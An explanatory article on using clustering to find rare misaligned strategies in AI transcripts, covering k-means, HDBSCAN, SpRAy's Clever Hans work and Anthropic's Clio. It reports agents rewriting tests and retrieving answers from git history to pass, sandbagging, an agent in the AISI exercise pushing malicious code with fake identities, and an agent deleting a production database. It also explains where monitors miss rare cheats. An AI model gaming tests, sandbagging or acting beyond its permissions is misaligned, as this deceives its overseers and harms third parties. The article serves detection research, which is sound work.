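# Clustering AI transcripts to find rare misaligned strategies

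## What average scores hide and how transcripts are grouped

Transcript clustering is a family of methods for finding out what AI systems do across many runs. An algorithm groups similar transcripts, and a person reads a few from each group instead of all of them. Researchers use it to look for behavior nobody thought to check for, including cheating too rare to noticeably change an average score.

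Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, attempts 10,000 programming tasks, and automatic tests accept its work on 6,000 of them. In 20 of those 6,000, the agent rewrote the tests to accept anything. The pass rate is 60.0% if the 20 count as passes and 59.8% if they count as failures. Chance alone typically shifts a pass rate measured on 10,000 tasks by about half a percentage point, so nobody could infer the cheating from a 0.2-point difference. Someone reading the 10,000 transcripts in random order would find the first case of cheating, on average, at about the 476th.

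### The basic terms

A transcript is the full record of one run, including the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning where the developer makes it available. Some papers call it a trace or a trajectory. An action is one step in a transcript, usually a single tool call such as a command or a file edit. A strategy is a recurring way of reaching an outcome, and runs on quite different tasks can share one. For example, rewriting a program's tests is the same strategy whether the program handles dates or invoices.

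Prevalence is the share of transcripts that show a given strategy, here 0.2%. It can also mean the share of actions, and the two figures can differ greatly. If each transcript holds 50 actions and each cheat takes one edit, the prevalence among actions is 20 in 500,000, or 0.004%.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test or reward instead of doing the intended task. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely in future. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) says that an exposed answer file does not invalidate a run if the agent never uses it. It measures the distortion as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In the example, that difference is at most 0.2 points, since a few of the 20 might have passed honestly. In *Maintaining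 Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass a violation only if there is evidence of a concrete trick, of intent, and of relevance to the grade. One agent in their audit wrote seven working tests but put them in the wrong file. It passed without meeting the requirements, and they did not count that as cheating.

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. In the example, a sandbagging run would be counted among the 4,000 failures, along with thousands of honest failures.

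### Why a rare strategy can matter

Cheating is sometimes common. Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI audited 3,810 passing transcripts. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, they confirmed violations on 73% of the passed tasks they compared for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and on none for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the rates for several models were between about 1% and 13%. A task counts toward these percentages if even one attempt at it contained a violation, so they do not convert directly into shares of transcripts. The agents also had differing access to the internet and to old versions of the code, so the percentages are a poor guide to any model's general tendency to cheat.

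How often a model cheats can vary widely between tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the RE-Bench cases by looking for implausibly high scores. That method does not work on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail and no score can exceed 1. It would also miss the 20 cheats in the running example, because each has the same score as an honest pass.

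Training can turn a rare strategy into the usual one. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle along with a test file that the models could also change. They first trained the models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of the kept solutions were cheats, which the filter missed because they also passed. After this stage, the models almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning on the test result then raised the cheating rate above 96% in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by overriding the check in the test file, much like the agent in the example. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same data, but its cheating rate stayed near zero.

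How often a model cheats at the start of training does not by itself determine how soon cheating becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding exercises and the first step in each at which at least half of the model's attempts were cheats. Some models with a higher initial rate took longer to reach that point than models that began with very little cheating. Models reached it sooner when they made more attempts per exercise. This may be partly because training can reward a trick once it has appeared, and more attempts make it more likely to appear. A trick that turns up in 0.2% of attempts has about a 3% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and about a 12% chance in 64.

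A strategy that never spreads may still do serious damage in one run. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 runs, though most were part of one sustained line of activity by a single agent. That agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Network monitoring raised the alarm when it detected data leaving through an anonymity service. Even a single action can cause actual loss. According to the founder of a small software company, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the firm's production database and its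 backups with one call in April 2026. That was a blunder, not a strategy, but a deliberate deletion would have done the same damage.

### Looking for a named behaviour, or for none

The obvious way to find the 20 cheats is to search the transcripts for specific behaviours. A rule can flag every transcript in which the agent edits a test file. A judge, which is a language model instructed to read a transcript and say whether it shows a described behaviour, can do the same with more discretion. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) calls this supervised monitoring. It depends on someone having thought of the behaviour beforehand, so the rule about test files would miss an agent that copied the finished answer from an old version of the code.

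In unsupervised monitoring, software arranges or groups records by similarity without being told which behaviour to look for. A person, or sometimes a model, then decides what each group means and whether anything in it is wrong. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) sorts a model's answers into two groups, then uses GPT-5.3 in place of a human expert to label 16 representative answers from each group as a hack, not a hack, or unclear.

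### The grouping tools

Most of the methods start with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. One that Zhong and colleagues use has 3,072 numbers. The embedding determines which texts count as similar, but not how large a group should be. If the numbers mostly reflect the subject of the task, 20 cheats on 20 different projects will lie in 20 different places, and no algorithm applied afterwards can easily group them together.

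K-means divides items into k clusters, where the user picks k in advance. It places k centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the sum of squared distances between items and their centres. Twenty cheating transcripts contribute little to a sum over 10,000, so k-means tends to form broad groups of similar spread and will rarely place a separate centre among the cheating transcripts unless they lie far from all the others.

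Hierarchical clustering, in its usual bottom-up form, starts with each transcript as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. This produces a tree, which the user cuts at some height to get the final clusters. The method sets no minimum cluster size, so a tight group of 20 transcripts can exist as its own branch. But if the user cuts the tree high enough to get a readable number of clusters, that branch may already have merged into a larger one.

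HDBSCAN is a density-based method that groups items lying close together with emptier space around them, and leaves the rest unclustered as noise. The user sets a minimum cluster size. If the minimum is 50, the 20 cheats cannot form a cluster by themselves. Lowering it to 5 makes that possible, but would probably also produce many other small clusters. There is no safe default. When Zhong and colleagues used the known answers to pick the best minimum for three collections of agent actions, they got 128, 256 and 2.

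Readers often see a two-dimensional map instead of the clusters themselves. The common technique for making one, t-SNE, tries to place each transcript near the transcripts most similar to it. Long distances on the map mean little, and so does the area of a clump. The user sets roughly how many neighbours count for each transcript. If that number is 30, each of the 20 cheats has only 19 other cheats to count, so its neighbours must also include transcripts without cheating, and the clump may blur into its surroundings. Zhong and colleagues warn that misconduct in very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster.

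Spectral clustering, which the 2019 work on image classifiers used, instead links similar items into a network and cuts it where the links are weak. *Gradient Fingerprints* compared k-means with several alternatives, including HDBSCAN and spectral clustering, and found that the choice made only a modest difference on mathematics problems. It settled on k-means with k set to 2, which is reasonable for splitting answers into two broad kinds. That setting is poorly suited to finding a strategy that appears in 0.2% of transcripts, because those transcripts would almost certainly end up in a group with thousands of honest ones.

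### Measures of accuracy

Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and we flag a cluster of 40 transcripts that includes 15 of those 20. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain cheating, which is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of transcripts with cheating that we flagged, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of transcripts without cheating that we flagged, which is 25 out of 9,980, or about 0.25%.

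A judge with better recall can still leave a reader with far more work. METR tested judges on MALT, its collection of labelled agent transcripts, and estimated that its staff could handle a false positive rate of around 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Applying the reward-hacking figures to the 10,000 transcripts gives the following results.

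| | Flagged | Cheats among them | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 40 | 40 | 15 | 37.5% | 75% | 0.25% |
| Judge at METR's rates | about 516 | about 17 | 3.4% | 87% | 5% |

The precision is low because the cheats are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of the 9,980 honest transcripts raises 499 false alarms, no matter how many of the 20 cheats it catches. For the same reason, you can't estimate real-world precision from a test collection like MALT. METR gathered its positive examples through keyword searches, odd scores and deliberate prompting, and says their frequency is not a meaningful estimate of how often the behaviour occurs.

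Many methods give every transcript a score instead of a yes or no. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen cheat scores higher than a randomly chosen honest transcript. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. METR's best judges reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. Even with an AUROC of 0.96, about 400 honest transcripts in the example rank above each cheat on average.

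Average precision is stricter than AUROC, and more useful when the cases are few. It is the average of the precision values measured at each of the 20 cheats, going down the ranking from the top. If all 20 cheats came first, the average precision would be 1. If they came right after 400 honest transcripts, it would be about 0.025, while the AUROC would still be 0.96. A random order gives roughly the prevalence, 0.002.

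### Together, in view, and recognised

Good scores of this kind can reflect quite different results. The first thing to check is whether a grouping method puts the rare runs together. It does if 18 of the 20 cheats share a cluster with seven honest transcripts, but not if the cheats are scattered across clusters based on programming project.

Even a nearly pure cluster doesn't help if nobody opens it. If 300 clusters are sorted by size and the one with those 25 transcripts is near the bottom, a reader who has time for only the first 30 will never see it, despite its excellent precision and recall. Whether readers notice the cluster depends on the ranking, the colours on the map or whatever else guides them, and needs to be tested separately.

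The reader also has to recognise what a transcript shows. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent searched a project's git history, the stored record of past changes, and retrieved the finished fix from it. The model called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they described the exploit to it. People are more reliable, but they still disagree. In the Scale AI audit, two authors independently sorted 39 passing transcripts into legitimate, unearned, and cheating, and agreed on 31. In a programming-contest task, METR found that agents often wrote code to read answers that they wrongly believed were stored on the machine. It counted those attempts as reward hacking, but acknowledged that it is not clear whether trying to read answers that do not exist is really cheating.

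## Grouping an image classifier's explanations, from 2019

Researchers made early use of clustering to expose hidden strategies in image classifiers, models that assign a label such as "horse" or "car" to a picture. A classifier leaves no messages or tool calls to read, so researchers can instead group explanations that show which parts of each picture led to its label. If most "horse" labels depend on the animal and a few depend on something else, those few may form their own group.

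In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) grouped the explanations of an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, but was found in 1907 to be reading his examiner's body language. In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect means reaching right answers through a cue that happens to accompany them in the data. A later review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, gives examples from medical imaging, where hospital identifiers have influenced models, and from language models that pick up on patterns in prompts. Such a classifier scores highly for an unintended reason, as a reward-hacking agent does, though the classifier does nothing to its test.

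### The tag on the horse pictures

The flawed classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises small patches of an image and then draws a linear boundary between classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a deep neural network pretrained on a much larger set of images. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector model and 81.6% for the network.

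About one in five of the horse pictures had a small copyright tag at the bottom, usually on the left. These pictures all came from the same horse-themed site. The Fisher vector model had learned to rely more on the tag than on the horse when classifying a picture as a horse.

Accuracy could not reveal this because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the tag about as often, so a model that looks for the tag classifies them correctly. Comparing the two models' scores would not have helped either, because the large differences were in classes other than horses, such as birds, where the Fisher vector model scored 45.9% and the network 80.8%.

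The tag's 20% share of horse photographs is a hundred times the 0.2% in the running example, but the tag was much rarer in the collection as a whole. If horses made up a twentieth of the photographs, tagged ones would be about 1% of the total. The clustering method looks at one class at a time, which alone raises the prevalence from about 1% to 20%. This big advantage depends on having the pictures labeled by class before the search starts.

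People first found the tag by looking at explanations of individual decisions. The team then checked whether clustering would find it automatically.

### Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation

The explanations were heatmaps, which give every pixel a number for how much it contributed to the decision. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes them by working backwards from the model's output. It starts with the model's score for "horse", written f(x) for an image x, and treats that score as an amount of relevance to share out. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

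$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is the contribution that neuron i in the layer below made to it. Suppose neuron j has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1. They then receive 4 and 2. In this basic form of the rule no relevance disappears on the way down, so the values of all the pixels p add up to the score that the method started with:

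$$\sum_p R_p=f(x)$$

A pixel can also have negative relevance, meaning it counted against the label. The Fisher vector model recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and in many pictures the boat itself had negative relevance because it covered the water.

The method needs access to the model's internal calculations. It also must be adapted somewhat for a Fisher vector model, which works with patches rather than single pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so the Fisher vector model's heatmaps are coarser than the network's.

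### From heatmaps to groups

The clustering method is called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It first computes a heatmap for every picture in one class, then shrinks each heatmap to a 20-by-20 grid by adding up the relevance within each cell. Each heatmap becomes a list of 400 numbers, and a given position in the list always refers to the same part of the picture. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.

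Next, SpRAy links each heatmap to its k nearest neighbours, the k heatmaps whose numbers are most similar. The researchers set k to the logarithm of the number of pictures. The links form a table W, with

$$w_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i \text{ or } j \text{ is among the other's } k \text{ nearest neighbours}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The graph Laplacian is L = D − W, where D is a table with each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It can be used to count the groups, so their number doesn't have to be chosen beforehand.

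For example, suppose we have seven heatmaps and reduce each one to two numbers, the relevance in the centre and the relevance in the bottom left corner.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Corner | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

With k set to 2, A links to B and D, and C also links to B and D, so the first four heatmaps form a square. E, F and G form a triangle. Every heatmap has two links, and the Laplacian is

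$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0&-1&0&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0&0&0&0\\0&-1&2&-1&0&0&0\\-1&0&-1&2&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&2&-1&-1\\0&0&0&0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&0&0&-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

L can be multiplied by a list of seven values, one for each heatmap. Each entry in the result is the sum of the differences between that heatmap's value and its neighbours' values. An eigenvector is a list that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If A to D have the value 1 and E to G have 0, all linked heatmaps have equal values, so the result is all zeros and the eigenvalue is 0. The same is true with the values swapped. L therefore has two zero eigenvalues, one for each separate group.

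The full set of eigenvalues is 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4. The jump from the second value to the third is the eigengap, and its position means there are two groups. In real data the groups are usually connected, so the first few eigenvalues are only close to zero and the jump is less clear.

The toy example also shows what happens when a strategy becomes too rare. If we remove G, E and F must still link to two neighbours each, but only one other tag heatmap is available to each, so both also link to A. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.76, 2, 3, 3 and 5.24. Only one zero is left, and the gap after the second eigenvalue has shrunk from 2 to about 1.24.

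A group with k or fewer members can't be completely separate, because each member's k nearest neighbours must include at least one from outside the group. With natural logarithms, k is about 6 for 500 pictures and 9 for 10,000. The 20 cheats in the running example would be numerous enough, but they would be completely separate only if each one's nearest neighbours were other cheats.

SpRAy groups the heatmaps by their entries in the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. In the seven-heatmap example, these entries are (1, 0) for A to D and (0, 1) for E to G, which k-means separates easily. The experiments used a normalised Laplacian, which adjusts for the number of links and makes classes of different sizes easier to compare. The researchers also drew a t-SNE map. Finally, a person looks at the pictures and heatmaps in each group and decides what the model was using.

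### Horses, aeroplanes and Atari games

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four groups. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of show jumping. In the other two, it relied on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The method split this one strategy in two, probably because the tag's position in the grid depended on the picture's shape.

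They ran the same analysis on the photographs and on the neural network's heatmaps. In both cases the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single connected group. The analysis arranged the photographs by composition and colour. A tag covering a few pixels has little effect on how similar two photographs are, but it can dominate a heatmap if the model relies on it.

A group of similar heatmaps doesn't prove that the tag changed the decision, so the team tested this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction didn't change. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model labelled it a horse. The Fisher vector model's recall was also considerably higher on horse pictures with the tag than on those without.

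Using SpRAy, the researchers also found a new problem, this time in how the neural network classified aeroplanes. The network takes square pictures, so the software extended each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this often added plain blue bands above and below. SpRAy identified a small group of aeroplane pictures whose heatmaps were strongest along those bands. The researchers had missed this pattern when they earlier inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand.

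They then tried other ways of making the pictures square. Filling the bands with random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, and filling them with sky blue lowered it least. Suitable plain bands raised the score for pictures without aeroplanes. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself, so the bands were a minor cue that an accuracy test would be unlikely to expose.

The same paper covers networks that play Atari games, which are closer to today's agents. In Video Pinball, the network ignored the flippers and steered the ball by nudging the table gently enough to avoid a penalty. The researchers noticed this from heatmaps in which the flippers had no relevance. They then applied SpRAy to 941 moments from about 95 seconds of one game. The groups matched phases of play, such as earning an extra ball at the top right or scoring repeatedly at the top left. None of them isolated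 the nudging, because the network nudged throughout and clustering can separate a strategy only when some of the data show a different one.

In Breakout, a game about knocking down a wall of bricks, SpRAy separated early play from the late stage in which the network kept the ball above the wall. Grouping the raw screen images instead produced many small groups, divided mostly by time. Both results come from a single game, so they don't show whether the method could find one cheating run among thousands.

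### Ranking a thousand classes

With 20 classes, a person can look at the eigenvalues of each one, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million pictures. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore added a score that ranks classes by how suspicious their heatmaps look.

For each class, their version of SpRAy produces several clusterings with different numbers of groups. Fisher discriminant analysis then measures how well separated the groups are, by comparing the distances between group averages with the spread inside each group. The class's score τ is the average over all the clusterings:

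$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb{K}}R(C)$$

Here 𝕂 is the set of clusterings and R(C) is the separation score of clustering C. A high τ means that some pictures in a class have heatmaps very unlike the rest, and a person looks at the classes with high τ first.

To test the ranking, the researchers examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged whether each contained a suspicious cue. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of such a cue. In the other two sets it was barely better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had one. The ranking can help people choose which classes to examine first, but a low score doesn't show that a class has no suspicious cues.

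The cues included a watermark that often appeared in a corner of garbage truck pictures, and two different watermarks in pictures of cartons. For the "stole" class (the garment), the model relied partly on the heads of shop mannequins. The "laptop" class contained many near-copies of one computer-generated lid with different patterns printed on it.

Checking only the most distinct group can miss an improper cue. Anders and colleagues divided pictures from the swimming trunks class into 32 groups, using relevance from a layer inside the network instead of from the pixels. The two most distinct groups held good pictures of trunks. The third held men's bare upper bodies, which the researchers considered an improper cue.

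The researchers also tested SpRAy on cues they had planted themselves. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they coloured 20% of the training pictures of one digit and trained a network, then repeated this for each of the ten digits. The separation score was clearly raised for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For 2 and 4, the networks had barely learned the colour, so there was little to find. The network trained with coloured 8s had learned it, and often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but its score was close to zero. So SpRAy can miss a cue present in a fifth of a class, even when the model uses it.

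Another experiment compared two ways of planting a small grey patch in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The researchers either put the patch on 25% of the aeroplane pictures, or put it on 10% of all pictures and relabelled those as aeroplanes. Spectral Signature, an existing method that looks for outliers in the network's internal activity, found the relabelled pictures with an AUROC of 1.0, but scored about 0.5 on the patched aeroplanes, no better than guessing. A frog labelled as an aeroplane stands out from real aeroplanes more than an aeroplane that differs only by a patch. An agent that does most of a task honestly and cheats in one step may be similarly hard to detect.

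### Removing the cue

Once a person has identified a bad group, its members can serve as examples for correcting the model. Anders and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. The first adds the cue to pictures from other classes and continues training, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. On the coloured digits, some of the original networks fell to about 10% accuracy when every test picture was coloured. After the correction, all the networks did almost as well on these pictures as on the normal test set, where they scored about 99%.

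The results on ImageNet were mixed. One cue was the pattern of cuts in pictures of jigsaw puzzles. When the researchers pasted this pattern onto every test picture, accuracy collapsed in a model given the same extra training without the correction. The corrected model's accuracy recovered to about 50%. Correcting for the garbage truck watermark made almost no difference.

The second method needs no further training. It estimates the direction v in the network's internal activity that distinguishes pictures with the cue from pictures without it. It then resets the activity x along that direction to z, the average for clean pictures:

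$$h(x)=x-vv^{\top}(x-z)$$

In one test, the researchers added the mannequin-head direction to the internal activity for pictures from 100 classes. On a scale where the largest score for each picture is 1, the average score for the correct label fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. The correction brought them back to 0.87 and 0.11. This recovery is partly expected, because the test added the same direction that the method removes, so the researchers also used heatmaps to check what the direction represented. At the layer used for these scores, the heatmaps highlighted both the mannequin's head and the garment. At a deeper layer, they highlighted almost only the head.

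### When only eight pictures break the pattern

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy with far fewer examples to see whether its groups could replace hand-made labels when data are scarce and a misleading cue is very strong.

In their simplest task, a network has to tell whether a small red square is dark or bright. The background is bright in 98% of the pictures with a dark square and dark in 98% of those with a bright square, so the network can nearly always get the answer from the background. There are 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures, which are used to choose between versions of a model. The rare cases here are the ones where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, because the square and background are both dark or both bright. Each of these two combinations appears in eight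 training pictures and two validation pictures.

The uncorrected network scored 97.5% on the validation pictures. It scored 51.1% on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, and 1.8% on the worst combination.

Delzer and Bender built nine such datasets, counting versions separately. Two combinations are rare in the symmetric versions, as in the task above, and only one is rare in the asymmetric versions. The other tasks were recognising smiles, with the strength of a watermark as the cue; blond hair, with the person's gender as the cue; and cancer in tissue samples, with the colouring typical of a hospital as the cue. The ninth dataset has 1,507 microscope pictures of ovarian follicles. It has a natural cue, the size of the follicle, and its smallest group makes up about 8% of the pictures.

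They could not get usable groups from SpRAy for four of the nine: both versions of the blond hair task, one version of the smile task and the symmetric version of the tissue task. The exceptional pictures were equally rare in the red square task, where SpRAy worked, and in the blond hair task, where it failed. The main difference was the cue. Background brightness is one simple property, but a model can infer gender from hair, make-up, a beard or the shape of the chin, so the heatmaps for gender don't fall into clear groups.

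For the other five, we can judge the groups by how well they substituted for the true labels. The study ran four correction methods with each kind of label. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each combination. RR-ClArC, a later relative of the methods by Anders and colleagues, penalises the network for reacting to the cue. The table gives these two methods' accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations.

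| Dataset | Uncorrected | Reweighting, true labels | Reweighting, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Red squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Smiles, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 77.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 76.1 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

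Across all four methods and five datasets, SpRAy's labels gave lower accuracy than the true labels in 14 of 20 comparisons and higher accuracy in five. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels did worse than no correction. These figures favor SpRAy because they leave out the four cases in which it failed completely.

In five comparisons, worse labels seem to produce better models, which would be odd. Delzer and Bender attribute this to unreliable model selection. With two validation pictures, the accuracy for a combination can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky answer can decide which version of a model is selected.

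They also doubt that other people could repeat their successes without knowing the cue beforehand. To get acceptable groups, they tried different network layers, numbers of eigenvectors and clustering algorithms, and sometimes marked the groups by hand on a map. Because they knew the cue, they could tell when a setting had worked, which someone searching for an unknown cue could not do. In their tests with true labels, a method that needs no group labels did best in six of the nine cases. It generates altered pictures that change the model's answer, then uses an expert, or in these tests a second model, to check whether the answer should have changed.

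### What the method needs, and what transcripts lack

SpRAy needs a person to judge whether a group's strategy is legitimate. People can also do this with agent transcripts, but much more slowly. A person can see within seconds that ten heatmaps all highlight the same corner, but reading a transcript with 50 actions may take several minutes, and the incriminating step may look routine.

It also needs enough examples of each strategy. A large collection of transcripts may well contain them, since 20 similar cheats would be enough to form a group. But SpRAy's best results came from searching within one class, where a fifth of the pictures had the tag. Sorting transcripts by task would raise the prevalence of cheating in the same way only if the cheats were concentrated in a few tasks, since 20 cheats spread evenly over 20 tasks would leave just one in each.

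The explanations have to be faithful, meaning they show what the model really used. This isn't guaranteed even for image classifiers. Anders and colleagues cite research in which people altered a model so that its heatmaps showed whatever they wanted while its predictions stayed the same. For a long transcript, it is hard even to say what the explanation should be, because relevance propagation breaks down one output score at a time and an agent produces thousands of words and commands in a run. The agent's written reasoning is easier to collect, but it is also model output and may leave out the real cause of an action.

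Transcripts clearly don't meet the requirement that the inputs line up. SpRAy can compare two heatmaps cell by cell because the bottom left corner of one picture corresponds to the bottom left corner of another. Even then, it split pictures with the same tag into two groups when the pictures had different shapes. Transcripts have no matching positions of this kind. One agent may rewrite the tests in its fourth action and another in its fortieth, in files with different names and in different programming languages. A comparison by position would match the first agent's edit with whatever the second agent did in its fourth action.

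## Clio and the clustering of millions of conversations, from 2024

Software can still compare transcripts that have no matching positions if a language model first describes each one in a sentence or two. Anthropic's Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", is an influential example of this approach. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) applied it to a million conversations with the Claude chatbot to learn what people use Claude for and to find kinds of misuse that nobody had anticipated. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

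### From a conversation to a place on a map

For each conversation, Clio starts with a question, which the researchers call a facet, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the conversation and answers in at most two English sentences, leaving out names and other private details. In an example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user pasted a quiz question about the American colonists' disputes with England. The model described this as a request to answer multiple-choice questions about the colonies' history with England.

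An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the lists. The researchers tried other clustering methods but found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though types of conversation blend into one another.

Next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It works from 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 outside summaries closest to the cluster's centre, which helps it pick a title that distinguishes the cluster from similar ones. The colonist question went into a cluster about multiple-choice questions on history and politics.

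A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio also builds a hierarchy. It sorts the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates and assigns every cluster to the best match. If there are L levels, the target number of clusters n shrinks by the same ratio at each step up:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}=\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

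If a three-level hierarchy has 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the ratio between levels is the square root of 10/1,000, or 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 clusters. Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree or view the clusters on a two-dimensional map, which they can colour by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per conversation. Reading and summarising the conversations accounts for $45 of that. Agent transcripts can be far longer. At 50,000 tokens each, the same number would cost about $1,270 to process at the same prices, still much less than paying people to read them.

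### What the accuracy test covered

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations that Claude had written, covering 20 broad topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without the list of topics. Claude then used the list to assign each cluster to a topic. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Accuracy was 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical subjects. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlap between subjects and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the test conversations worse.

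They report no test with a rare topic. The 20 topics in the first set average 974 conversations each. In the second set, academic cheating has 763, or about 4% of the total. A topic with a prevalence of 0.2% would have only about 39 conversations, and getting all of them wrong would lower the accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. The 94% accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of whether Clio can find a topic that rare.

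The score also doesn't measure finer distinctions. Claude wrote the conversations from narrower subtopics, such as how the S&P 500 has performed against other indexes, but a conversation counted as correct if Clio put it anywhere under the right broad topic. Without the list of topics, Clio sometimes produced vague categories. It put many of the conversations about geopolitics into a category about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

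In a separate check, people read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations with several topics sometimes omitted some of the user's requests. In these cases, the model typically focused on the more harmful requests, if there were any. That may help detect obvious misuse, but a summary of 50 actions could easily leave out one routine-looking edit to a test file.

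All these tests concerned the topic of a conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers not to cite the accuracy figures to support clusters about the model's behaviour, because the original study didn't validate such clusters.

### Three uses in safety work

The first use was finding coordinated abuse. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that announced the system, reports that in late September 2024 the company discovered a network of automated accounts using Claude to write search-engine spam. Many of the accounts asked for keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, since anyone may request keywords for a blog, but the accounts were plainly working together. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* reports that the network appeared as an "island" on the map, apart from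 more popular subjects. Anthropic investigated and removed the accounts.

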